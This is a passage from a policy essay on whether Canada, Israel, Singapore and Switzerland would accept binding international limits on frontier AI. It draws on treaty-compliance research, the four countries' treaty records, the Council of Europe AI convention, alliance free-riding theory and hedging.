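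Soft law can therefore be a compromise between weak and strong states. The strong state avoids a firm commitment, and the weak one gets a text it can cite and perhaps tighten later. A government that would prefer a treaty may reasonably settle for a declaration that Washington and Beijing will both sign, rather than a treaty that neither will, so a small state's signature on a soft text does not show that it preferred soft law.

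The stronger side also influences which kind of law gets proposed. In the late twentieth century, the United States pursued formal patent rules for biotechnology, where bargaining power was fairly even, but relied on bilateral deals for semiconductors, where it was strongest. Frontier AI looks more like the semiconductor case. Pax Silica, for instance, is non-binding and centred on the United States.

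### Who writes the rules, and who does the paperwork?

Great powers have often written exemptions for themselves into binding rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament, and bars all other members from having them. The same five have vetoes in the UN Security Council. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reserves places on its governing board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. An agreement to limit frontier AI could easily copy this arrangement and give the most influence to the countries with the most computing power. Canada usually holds one of the reserved nuclear seats, but none of the four states could count on an equivalent seat for AI.

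Thorhallsson and Steinsson accept that dominant states bias the rules in their own favour but, drawing on the political scientist David Lake, argue that small states still escape some of the worst effects of having no rules. The NPT partly supports this argument. Switzerland gave up its nuclear option under an unequal treaty, but it also got a world with fewer nuclear-armed countries than many people feared in the 1960s.

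A small state can win a case under binding rules and still not get the other side to comply. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with roughly 90,000 people, won a WTO case in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling, but the United States did not lift them. The WTO allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but higher barriers against American goods would mostly have hurt Antiguans, and the dispute continued. Costa Rica did better in the underwear case because the United States had little at stake and let its restriction lapse.

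Treaties also create work for small civil services, which have to draft laws, file reports and host inspectors. Thorhallsson and Steinsson cite an account that only two citizens working in newly independent Tuvalu had university degrees. Several Pacific island states share offices in New York with Australia to keep missions at the UN, and Luxembourg has sometimes let Belgium represent it at EU meetings.

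This objection is weaker for Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland, which are rich and have capable civil services. International organisations can also reduce the burden, because their staff do research that small governments would otherwise have to do themselves. Small, rich democracies also hold more than their share of posts in the UN Secretariat. But a regime for frontier AI would need people who can read the records of a training run, and AI companies pay them very well.

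Security may be a bigger obstacle than headcount. Early in the Cold War, the United States refused to share intelligence with Iceland because Iceland could not store it safely. Inspection reports on frontier models would be at least as sensitive, so a restraint regime might keep the details from members with weak cyber defences. The small countries would then miss much of the information that made the regime attractive to them.

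### Do treaties change behaviour?

The most damaging objection concerns the evidence that treaties work. By the early 1990s, scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes had found that states generally keep their treaty obligations with very little enforcement. They attributed most violations to ambiguous texts, weak administration or events outside a government's control. To reduce violations, they favoured better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and more openness about each party's actions. This was encouraging for small states, which cannot punish states that break treaties.

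Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that this conclusion rested on a biased sample. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and in a district that made no cuts. She hears mistakes about equally often in both and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

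A fair test therefore has to take account of what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties offer larger benefits, but they also make cheating more tempting. Suppose that a state gains *g* by cheating for one period, and that the treaty is worth *b* to it in every period that the parties cooperate. If the others respond by abandoning cooperation for *n* periods, the threat deters cheating only when

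*g* ≤ *b*(*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ⁿ),

where *d* is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period. Downs and colleagues set *d* at 0.95 in a model of two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 percent. At that value, two periods of punishment cost a cheater about 1.85 times *b*, and permanent punishment costs 19 times *b*. The gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty as the agreed cuts get larger. In their example, two periods of punishment are enough to support a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

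The result is awkward for small states, because their withdrawal from a restraint regime would hardly hurt a great power. If Singapore answered an American violation by cancelling its promise not to train frontier models, the United States would lose almost nothing, since Singapore was not training any. Small members could help detect cheating, but to deter it they would depend on the United States and China fearing each other's response.

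The same treaty can also be deeper for some members than for others. A cap on very large training runs would be shallow for Switzerland, which has no frontier developer, and deep for the United States. Swiss compliance would therefore be weak evidence of commitment. Switzerland's willingness to open data centres to inspectors, control chip exports or limit what its universities publish would be a much better test.

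### The four countries' record on five treaties

Older treaties on weapons and war crimes suggest how the four states act when the obligations are serious. The table covers the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, the Rome Statute that created the International Criminal Court, and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Signing obliges a state not to undermine a treaty's purpose, and ratifying makes it a full party once the treaty is in force.

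| Treaty and date it took effect | Canada | Israel | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, March 1970 | Signed July 1968; ratified January 1969 | Not signed | Signed February 1970; ratified March 1976 | Signed November 1969; ratified March 1977 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, April 1997 | Signed January 1993; ratified September 1995 | Signed January 1993; not ratified | Signed January 1993; ratified May 1997 | Signed January 1993; ratified March 1995 |
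| Mine Ban Treaty, March 1999 | Signed and ratified December 1997 | Not signed | Not signed | Signed December 1997; ratified March 1998 |
| Rome Statute, July 2002 | Signed December 1998; ratified July 2000 | Signed December 2000; said in 2002 that it would not ratify | Not signed | Signed July 1998; ratified October 2001 |
| Nuclear ban treaty, January 2021 | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

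Size explains very little about how many of the treaties these states have ratified, or when. Israel and Switzerland have similar populations, but Switzerland has ratified four and Israel none. Canada, by far the largest state, has also ratified four, each before it took effect. Singapore, the smallest, has ratified two, both after they took effect. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention less than a month after the United States and China had both done so, which is roughly how a state would act if it wanted binding rules but didn't want to go first.

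The threat a country faces fits the record better. Canada and Switzerland have peaceful neighbours, and giving up landmines or chemical weapons did little to reduce their security. Israel has fought several of its neighbours, some of which stayed outside the chemical weapons treaty for decades, and Egypt has never joined. Singapore is less exposed than Israel, but it has much larger neighbours and almost no territory to retreat into. It stopped exporting landmines in the 1990s but insisted on a country's right to use them in self-defence. According to the theory of binding rules, insecure states need law most, but in this group the more insecure countries have been less willing to give up weapons by treaty.

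Alliances matter too, though less consistently than shelter theory suggests. Canada led the campaign for the landmine ban and ratified the Rome Statute, although the United States had left the landmine talks and voted against the statute. Canada did not lose American protection over either treaty. To avoid trouble, though, it recorded its understanding that Canadian troops could still operate alongside allies that used mines.

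The nuclear ban was different because Canada's own defence relies on American nuclear weapons through NATO. Canada boycotted the negotiations, as did Israel. The alliance therefore restrained Canada much more when a treaty would have outlawed the weapons that protect it than when the United States merely disliked the treaty. Which precedent applies to frontier AI depends on how central the most capable models become to American defence. If Washington came to see them as it sees nuclear weapons, Canada's enthusiasm for banning landmines would be a poor basis for predicting its position on AI limits.

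Switzerland, though neutral, voted for the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 but then declined to sign it. A government working group had reasoned that, if attacked, Switzerland might want to cooperate with nuclear-armed states or their allies. Singapore was the only state to abstain in the vote. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which are also small and rich, all ratified the treaty. Small states value equal votes, and 122 states voted for the treaty, but it does not bind the nuclear-armed states it was mainly about, because none of them has joined.

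### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Only one binding international treaty deals specifically with AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026), but it does not limit how powerful a model may be.

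Israel and the United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the first day. Canada followed on 11 February 2025 and Switzerland on 27 March, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. As of October 2026, Israel, Canada and Switzerland had not ratified it. The EU was the only one of the 21 signatories that had, in May 2026. The convention was not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Switzerland is a member, so its ratification would count towards both numbers.

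Singapore has not signed the convention, but this is weak evidence of reluctance. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the Council took part in the negotiations, none of them from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Only the Council's members, the EU and the countries that helped to negotiate the convention can sign it, so Singapore would have had to ask for a seat at the talks several years earlier. Other countries can join after the convention takes effect, if the existing parties agree to invite them.

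The convention's exclusions help explain why Israel signed early despite its record on the five older treaties. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties can also exempt activities that protect their national security. Israel could therefore sign without accepting any limit on military AI, where a limit would have hurt it most. The United States signed on the same day, which made the decision easier still, so shelter theory explains it just as well.

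The convention also places only loose obligations on governments regarding private companies. Each government can apply the convention's principles to companies directly or deal with companies through other measures. Norway declared it would apply the principles directly, and the EU said it would rely on its AI Act. Since private companies build most frontier models, this flexibility leaves out much of what a restraint regime would have to cover.

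Schwab and colleagues searched the text for two dangers particularly associated with advanced models, loss of human control and help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and found neither. In Downs and colleagues' terms, this is a shallow treaty for the four countries, and signing it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a deep one. The slow ratification is slightly better evidence. If governments take years to complete an agreement that exempts defence, they are unlikely to be quick about one that requires inspections of data centres.

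### What the four have put into their own law

Domestic law is another way to judge how willing these governments are to impose binding rules on AI. The survey of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues includes all four countries. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the team searched laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing risks to society, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The team also recorded when a completed search had found nothing, to distinguish missing provisions from incomplete research.

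The paper reports 382 provisions in 101 documents. Of these, 85 (22 percent) were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of those 85. In evaluation, the area closest to a restraint regime, only six of 136 provisions (about 4 percent) were in binding law. The claim that only the EU places a binding evaluation duty on developers seems slightly too strong, because the paper's detailed findings also count a South Korean law that took effect in 2026. By either count, none of the four countries has such a duty.

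Their entries differ a good deal:

- Canada has provisions on risk assessment, evaluation and prohibitions, a few of them binding, but no duty to report serious incidents. Its AI safety institute, recently renamed, can test models but cannot enforce anything. A Canadian expert told the researchers that the government was giving priority to commercialisation, and that its voluntary code carried little weight because major frontier developers had not signed it.
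- Israel has eight provisions in three documents, none of them binding law, and nothing on risks to society. Three of the eight concern incident reporting. The anti-money-laundering authority, for instance, tells financial firms to report suspected fraud that involves generative AI, using a reporting system that already existed.
- Singapore has 27 provisions in 13 documents and covers all four areas. Three of the documents are binding law. Its detailed methods for testing models are voluntary, although the government has undertaken to test frontier models itself.
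- Switzerland has a single document, which is not binding and contains only prohibitions. An expert reviewer put this down to the EU's AI Act, which already applies to Swiss companies that sell in the EU.

The four countries score between 5.8 and 6.7 out of 10 on the researchers' index of national weight, so differences in weight can hardly explain why their records differ so much. Singapore has written far more guidance than Switzerland, but it does not require much more of developers.

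Domestic policy doesn't show that all four prefer soft law internationally. A government may decline to regulate developers because the important ones are abroad and would ignore its rules, which is a reason to want a treaty. Switzerland has called for minimal global rules on AI despite having almost none of its own. Guidance that isn't legally binding can also put strong pressure on companies. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and Singapore's regulators may have similar influence over firms they license. The study excludes defence and national security, where Israel would find international limits on AI hardest to accept.

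Domestic law is better evidence of how ready a country is to carry out a treaty than of whether it wants one. Singapore has tests and experienced regulators to build on, and Canada has an institute that could do some of the technical work. Switzerland would start with almost nothing, so it might take years to ratify a treaty even if its government were eager to sign. Canada's record is also some evidence of what it prefers, because it could impose a binding evaluation duty on Cohere and has chosen not to.

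## When do small states leave the cost of restraint to others?

A government can want binding limits on frontier AI and still hope that other countries will bear the burden. If the United States and China slowed the development of dangerous models, Switzerland would be safer whether or not it had signed an agreement. Economists call such a benefit a public good because its suppliers cannot easily keep others from enjoying it, and one country's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Small states have a particular reason to free-ride because their own contributions change little.

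### A large ally and a small one

The standard explanation of free-riding between states comes from research on NATO. In the early 1960s, many Americans complained that the smaller allies spent too little on defence, and some blamed a lack of responsibility. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) showed in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that national self-interest alone would produce the same pattern. They argued mainly with diagrams, but simple algebra gives the same result.

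Suppose that each state *i* chooses a contribution *q*ᵢ to maximise

*v*ᵢ*B*(*Q*) − *cq*ᵢ,

where *Q* is the total that all states contribute, *B*(*Q*) is the protection that this total buys, *v*ᵢ is how much state *i* values protection, and *c* is the cost of one unit. Let *B*(*Q*) = 2√*Q*, so that each extra unit helps less than the one before, and let *c* = 1. A large state has *v* = 10 and a small one has *v* = 1.

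Each state keeps contributing until one more unit would be worth less to it than the unit costs. That unit is worth *v*/√*Q*, so the large state wants a total of 100 and the small state wants a total of 1. Once the large state has supplied 100, another unit would be worth only 0.1 to the small state but cost it 1, so the small state supplies nothing. Its net benefit is 20, compared with 1 if it had acted alone.

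An extra unit is worth 11/√*Q* to the two states jointly, so the best total for them is 121. The last 21 units are worth 20 to the large state, slightly too little for it to provide them alone, and 2 to the small state. One small free-rider therefore does hardly any harm in this example. With ten such states, however, the best total would be 400, and the large state would still stop at 100.

Olson and Zeckhauser's main remedy was for allies to split the cost of each additional unit by fixed percentages. If the large state paid ten-elevenths and the small state paid one-eleventh, both would want 121 units. A restraint regime could pay for its inspectors this way. But the small state's net benefit would fall from 20 to 11, so it would need some other reason to agree.

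Olson and Zeckhauser also thought small allies usually have the better bargaining position. A large ally loses more if the common defence weakens, so its threats to stop contributing are hard to believe, and it gains little from any extra the small ally might contribute. This argument is weaker when the large state can threaten something unrelated, such as tariffs or cuts to chip supplies.

### How well the theory fits NATO

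The theory fit the early data reasonably well. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by economic size and by the share of output spent on defence in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 percent, Canada 4.4 percent and Luxembourg, the smallest, 1.7 percent. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. In 1960 it was 0.64. The largest exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest defence share because it was fighting to keep its African colonies. Leaving Portugal out raises the 1964 correlation to about 0.73.

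The pattern reversed for NATO's pipelines and supply depots, which the allies paid for by agreed percentages. Smaller members spent a larger share of their income on these facilities than big members did, with a correlation of −0.54. This only partly supports the argument for cost-sharing, because the facilities were in continental Europe and brought money to the countries that hosted them.

The correlation between allies' size and defence share fell from 0.32 in 1960 to 0.10 in 1975, according to calculations by Todd Sandler and John Forbes described in *Free-riding in alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2015). Sandler and Forbes's 1960 figure is half of Olson and Zeckhauser's, so the result evidently depends a good deal on the data and method. Sandler and Forbes attributed the decline to NATO's change of strategy in 1967, when it began to rely less on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation.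 An American nuclear threat might protect every ally at once, while conventional forces such as a Danish tank battalion mostly protect the country that provides them.

Plümper and Neumayer raise a more basic objection: the United States has military interests all over the world, so it would spend a larger share of its income than Denmark even without NATO. They therefore looked at changes in spending instead of levels. For 12 of the smaller allies between 1956 and 1988, they estimated how much each ally's spending responded when American spending rose and when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. They counted an ally as a free-rider if its two responses added up to less than 1.

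By this measure, every ally except Portugal was a free-rider, although West Germany's result was uncertain in further checks. But the extent of free-riding was barely correlated with size (0.10). Countries close to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, free-rode less. Canada's two responses added up to about −0.15, so its spending did not follow either superpower's. Britain had the lowest total, about −0.36, though its economy was one of NATO's biggest. That may be unfair to Britain, which was already spending heavily. Plümper and Neumayer accept that their method does not account for each country's starting level of spending.

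More recent work suggests that free-riding in NATO is real but slow and partial. *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, 2024) covers 27 allies with data up to 2021, and estimates that if all of a member's allies permanently raised their spending by 1 percent, that member would cut its own by a cumulative 0.21 to 0.31 percent over 15 years.

The prediction that small allies free-ride has less support outside NATO. Political scientist Josh Alley examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that economically small members free-ride, according to Poliscidata's summary, *Free-Riding in Alliances?* Statecraft Lab (2021), a University of Virginia research group, suggests this is because an ally's protection may not be a true public good and because allies bargain over who pays.

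By 2026, NATO spending partly contradicted the original pattern. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) projected that five allies would spend at least 3.5 percent of GDP on core defence that year. News.at's *Fünf NATO-Mitgliedstaaten erreichen 2026 Fünf-Prozent-Ziel* (2026) lists them as Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. The American share was about 3.2 percent, down from 3.71 percent in 2014 (Jassem, *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence?*, 2026). The three Baltic states have fewer than three million people each, but they border Russia and depend heavily on American goodwill. Slovenia, also small but much further from Russia, was due to spend only 1.61 percent, according to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026).

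Critics of American alliances still see free-riding on a large scale. The Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank, calculates that US allies account for about 36 percent of world output but only 24 percent of military spending. Plümper and Neumayer's objection applies here too, because some of the gap reflects America's wider ambitions.

Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of which states would accept the burden of limits on AI. The Baltic states spend more on defence because they border Russia and feel threatened, but a dangerous AI model could harm distant countries as easily as near ones. Differences between Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland are more likely to come from how seriously each government takes the danger, what it would give up by accepting limits, and how hard Washington pushes.

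### When the lowest contribution sets the level

Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that contributions add up, so that a large country can make up for a small one. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to many public goods do not add up this way. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the lowest contributor supplies. For example, if each family on a low-lying island builds the sea wall along its own land, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. With a best-shot good, only the highest contribution matters. A vaccine comes close, because one good vaccine can serve every country.

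The same two states behave very differently if protection depends on the lower of their contributions. The small state still wants a level of 1, and the large state cannot raise protection above that by contributing more. The large state's net benefit falls from 100 to 19. Their combined net benefit would be highest if each supplied about 30, but the small state would then be about 20 worse off and the large state about 61 better off. The large state therefore has a strong reason to pay the small one, or pressure it, to contribute more.

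This conclusion also depends on costs. If restraint cost the small state only a tenth as much per unit, it would choose a level of 100 without any payment. The weakest link is the country for which restraint is most costly relative to the value it puts on safety, which is not necessarily the smallest country.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), uses smallpox to show how a weakest-link problem can be solved. Vaccinators had to eliminate the disease everywhere, because an outbreak in one poor country could reinfect the rest. They reached the last natural case in Somalia in 1977, and foreign donors paid about a third of the campaign's roughly $300 million cost. Barrett treats mutual restraint, in which states provide a benefit by not doing something, as a separate category. His examples include limits on nuclear testing, and a limit on AI training would be similar. Restraint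 is difficult because a government may have to give up something profitable.

Large states sometimes use pressure instead of payment, as the United States did against Swiss bank secrecy. For decades, foreigners could hide money in Switzerland from their own tax authorities, and Swiss banks profited while other countries lost tax revenue. In 2009, the Swiss bank UBS paid $780 million to settle American charges that it had helped clients evade tax. By 2018, Switzerland and Singapore were both automatically sharing account data with dozens of foreign governments. The United States did the most to end Swiss secrecy, but it has done some free-riding itself because it never joined that data-sharing scheme.

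Laboratory experiments support the distinction. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. This makes sense because a player who contributes nothing to a weakest-link good loses the whole benefit. But players in an experiment have no data-centre industries to protect, and governments with different costs may want very different levels of restraint.

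### Which kind of good is AI restraint?

Frontier AI has features of all three cases. The leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China, which favours free-riding. As long as no other country can train a frontier model, an agreement between those two would supply most of the protection, and a Swiss promise would add almost nothing. Research on testing and controlling advanced models is closer to a best-shot good. One reliable method would help every country that learned of it, so most governments can wait for someone else to fund it.

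In other ways, AI is more like a weakest-link problem, in which one permissive country could undo much of what the others had achieved. Chips and researchers can move abroad, and a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can be copied onto ordinary storage devices. If limits applied only in the United States and China, a developer could move its next big training run to a country outside the agreement.

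Only countries with enough chips and electricity to host a large training run would have this effect. A poor country with frequent power cuts can safely stay out. Singapore matters more because it has many data centres, and Canada because it has land and plentiful hydroelectricity. Stealing or leaking model weights requires much less equipment, so more countries matter for security against theft.

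The United States and China could reduce the number of countries whose refusal to join matters by controlling where chips go. Countries that could not get enough chips for a large training run would do little damage by staying out and would have little to bargain with. Better training methods would have the opposite effect, because more countries could then reach a dangerous level of capability with the chips they already had. Free-riding might therefore be the main problem in the early years of an agreement, and permissive hosts might become a growing problem later.

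Restraint on frontier AI is probably what economists call a weaker-link good, where the smallest contributions matter most but larger ones still help. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that the right institutions can increase cooperation in such cases, even when each country acts in its own interest. For AI, that probably means paying for inspectors in countries that would not hire their own.

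### Three kinds of behaviour that look alike

A small state that contributes little may be doing one of three different things. The table gives an example of each from outside AI and shows what each might look like under limits on frontier AI.

| | Example outside AI | Under a restraint regime | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying outside and benefiting | Switzerland is close to several NATO members and does not pay for the alliance | Hosting developers that leave member countries | Chip imports and large training runs grow after other countries impose limits |
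| Joining without enforcing | Spain endorsed NATO's new spending goal but does not plan to meet it in full | Ratifying the agreement but not hiring inspectors or checking data centres | Laws without budgets, delayed visits, and violations that only outsiders discover |
| Joining because it costs nothing | Landlocked Switzerland belongs to the commission that regulates whaling | Promising not to train frontier models when no local company could | No change in law, spending or investment |

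Staying outside is free-riding in the strict sense, but the motive can be hard to establish. Switzerland was neutral long before NATO existed, so nobody can say it stayed neutral to save money. Its defence budget is below 1 percent of GDP, but that figure leaves out some of the cost of conscription, which Swiss men and their employers bear.

Joining an agreement without enforcing it is harder to see than open dissent. Associated Press' *NATO chief demands allies present credible plans to reach defense spending targets* (2026) reports that Spain said it could meet NATO's security requirements without spending 5 percent of GDP. A government that disliked an AI agreement could be less open. It could pass the required law and then assign enforcement to three officials who had never seen the records of a training run.

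A country that joins because it gives up nothing by doing so is not really free-riding, since it has little to contribute on that particular point. But as with any shallow treaty, its signature is weak evidence of concern about AI, because a completely indifferent government could sign as readily as a deeply concerned one. The signature would be stronger evidence if Washington strongly opposed the agreement.

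Giving up a capability can still be a contribution if the country could otherwise have had it. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, argues that European allies only appear to free-ride because they agreed, in a Cold War bargain, not to acquire nuclear weapons. This argument works much better for West Germany, which could have built them, than for Luxembourg. In AI, it fits Canada best, because Cohere might one day reach the frontier threshold.

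The stronger partner may also prefer an unequal arrangement. *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, a National Interest review of Brian Blankenship's book, describes unequal burdens as partly a deliberate American choice, because allies with weaker forces are easier to influence. An American government might similarly prefer its partners to buy American models and not train frontier models themselves. If so, it would be unreasonable to call those partners free-riders for doing what the United States wanted.

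### What a costly contribution would look like

The most informative contributions are those that a government would rather avoid. They differ a good deal among the four countries:

- For Singapore, the clearest would be to turn away a data-centre investment on the scale of Amazon's because the owner refused inspection.
- For Israel, it would be letting outsiders check whether its military and intelligence agencies were using chips for a forbidden run. Opening only commercial data centres would cost it much less.
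- For Canada, it would be a binding limit that could affect Cohere, especially if American competitors did not yet face the same limit.
- For Switzerland, apart from limits on what its universities publish, the best test may be money, because it could pay for a large share of the verification work.

Olson and Zeckhauser compared what 97 UN members paid in 1961 with what their assessments required, and found that countries with larger economies did better at meeting their quotas (a correlation of 0.40). If an AI inspectorate set fixed national shares, countries with smaller economies could likewise fall short. Payments received, inspectors hired and visits completed would therefore be better evidence of a country's support than the size of its pledge.

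A small contribution would not prove free-riding. An observer would also need to show that the country benefited from the regime, could have afforded more, and held back because others were already paying. Following Plümper and Neumayer's method, they would look for changes in the contribution. If Canada cut the budget of its AI safety institute soon after the United States and China agreed to pay for inspections, and had no other obvious reason to, that would be fairly good evidence of free-riding, and much stronger evidence than a budget that had always been small.

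Researchers can also study how governments respond to specific requests. Elias, a political scientist, collected 144 requests that the United States made to local allies during the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies free-rode about 45 percent of the time, and this depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit. Researchers could keep a similar record for AI, listing each request for money, chip records or data-centre access and the government's reply.

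Elias's result also suggests how a regime could reduce free-riding. Outsiders would still benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, but the regime could reserve other benefits for members, such as early access to tested models or help with cyber defence. These would have to compete with the profits from hosting developers that had left member countries. Waiting could also become less attractive if the agreement took effect only once enough countries had joined.

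### Why small states sometimes give more than their share

Small states often contribute far more than the simplest version of the theory allows. In foreign aid, early evidence supported the theory. Olson and Zeckhauser found a correlation of 0.77 between a donor's national income and the share of it given as aid in 1960. In a second set of data, for 1962, the correlation was 0.44 and not statistically significant. The leading donors have since changed. In 2024, only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark met the UN's target of giving 0.7 percent of national income, while the United States gave about 0.2 percent. Norway has also overtaken the United States in defence spending per person, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025, updated April 2026).

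Olson and Zeckhauser gave part of the explanation, which is that a contribution can bring private benefits, such as prestige, contracts or influence, as well as the shared one. In the worked example, the small state would start to contribute once each unit brought it a private return of more than nine-tenths of the unit's cost. That is a lot to expect from paying into a general fund, but it is more plausible for a specialised job that few other countries can do.

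Chemical weapons inspections are a good precedent for how small states could help enforce an AI agreement. Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory and Singapore's DSO National Laboratories both belong to the network that analyses samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. This costs little compared with a military budget, and it gives both countries expertise and a reputation for reliability. Under an AI agreement, they could test models, examine chips for tampering or train inspectors. Canada could offer help from its AI safety institute and university researchers.

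A country can do this kind of work and still free-ride on the more burdensome obligations. Singapore could run an excellent testing laboratory while leaving foreign-owned data centres largely unchecked, and Israel could send good engineers to an inspectorate while barring it from Israeli military sites. The free-riding account therefore predicts that all four countries would share expertise generously but be much more reluctant to accept losses. It also predicts that Switzerland would sign most readily, because it would give up the least at first, and that Singapore would hold out longest for payment or for an assurance that rival data-centre hubs would accept the same checks.

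## How do small states hedge, and does AI leave them room to?

A government that puts off joining limits on frontier AI may be trying to avoid offending the United States or China rather than to save money. International relations scholars call this hedging, a term borrowed from finance, where an investor buys one asset to offset possible losses on another. A hedging state similarly arranges its ties with rival great powers so that they partly offset one another.

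### What counts as hedging

A hedger avoids clearly taking a side, unlike a state that balances against a strong power or bandwagons with it. A neutral state such as Switzerland also avoids taking sides, but it publicly promises to stay out of other countries' wars. A hedger makes no such promise and usually cooperates with both rivals, sometimes militarily.

*Meeting the China challenge* (Goh, 2005), a study of Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, provides one of the most widely used definitions of hedging. Under this definition, states hedge when they cannot decide on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality, and instead cultivate a middle position that avoids favouring one great power at the obvious expense of another. Southeast Asian governments did this by drawing China into trade and regional institutions while helping the United States keep forces nearby.

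In BiblioAsia's *Rising Dragon, Crouching Tigers?*, the Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik divides a hedging state's policies into two sets that work against each other. The returns-maximising set includes trading with a rising power, drawing it into regular meetings and supporting it on selected issues. The risk-contingency set, which limits the damage if the relationship goes wrong, includes defence partnerships, better weapons and diplomacy to stop any one power from dominating. A state is hedging only if it pursues both sets. Kuik (2022) later described hedging as a way to maximise insurance when uncertainty and the stakes are both high.

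*Reassessing hedging* (Lim and Cooper, 2015) defines hedging more strictly. It leaves out activities that involve no security trade-off, which excludes most commerce and diplomacy. Under this definition, a state hedges only if its signals leave unclear how far it shares a great power's security interests. By staying ambiguous, the state gives up some of the protection that a clear alignment would bring.

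The three definitions classify Vietnam differently. In the 2010s, Vietnam opposed China's claims in the South China Sea and deepened its defence ties with the United States, while still trading heavily with China. *Light or Heavy Hedging* (2020) describes Kuik's scale, which runs from complete rejection of a great power to complete acceptance, with hedging in between. Kuik called Vietnam a heavy hedger because its defiance of China was unusually strong but it kept up the relationship. Lim and Cooper disregarded the trade, saw a growing alignment with Washington, and concluded that Vietnam was not hedging. Goh originally counted Vietnam as a hedger that lacked better options, but in The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* (2016), she put it in a separate group of countries constrained by China.

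In *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia* (2019), Haacke found similar disagreements throughout the literature. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian state that other scholars consistently classed as a hedger, and Haacke disputed that classification too. In his view, states hedge against risks, which are harms that may occur later, and balance against threats that exist now. He concluded that Singapore was balancing against China, partly because Singapore's leaders described freedom of navigation as a matter of survival. He also complained that Kuik's category is so broad that few small states fall outside it, which is much the same problem that shelter theory has.

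For AI, Kuik's definition describes what governments do, but Lim and Cooper's is better for prediction. A ministry that runs Chinese models on American chips is hedging in Kuik's sense. It would meet Lim and Cooper's stricter definition only if the choice made Washington less sure of the country's support. Goh now accepts that formal allies of a great power cannot really hedge in this way, which would exclude Canada. Israel has no such treaty, but it relies so heavily on Washington that it has little room to be ambiguous about its alignment. The theory therefore applies mainly to Singapore, and to a lesser extent to Switzerland.

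### When hedging works

Korolev, in *When Hedging Fails* (2025), judges hedging by whether a state keeps its territory and its freedom to make its own decisions. Korolev compares Georgia and Ukraine, where he thinks hedging failed, with Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines, where it succeeded at least partly. His work and the earlier research he reviews suggest three conditions for success:

- The state faces no immediate threat. If a great power may soon attack, the state needs a committed protector, which will expect loyalty in return.
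- The rivals tolerate ambiguity. They are more likely to do so when each is unsure of the other's strength and intentions, and when neither is recruiting military partners on the other's doorstep.
- The state can reverse its ties. A government can cancel a joint exercise within weeks, but closing a permanent foreign base is much harder.

Korolev adds that a hedger needs a protector or an institution that would actually help in a crisis, and leaders who judge accurately how much help to expect. Georgia's leaders thought the Russian army was too backward to invade, but it invaded in 2008. President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines was unsure that the United States would defend his country against China, and hedged between the two. The Philippines returned to balancing against China after Washington reaffirmed its commitment. Korolev counts this as a partial success, because the country became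 safer but gave up some autonomy.

Korolev studied only five cases and chose them partly because their outcomes differed. It is also hard to measure a leader's prudence without being influenced by the outcome. Georgia is a questionable example of hedging, since its government was openly seeking NATO membership before the war. The argument about rivalry is more convincing than the one about prudence, because researchers can observe military deployments and defence agreements before they know whether hedging has worked.

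### Why it collapses when rivalry sharpens

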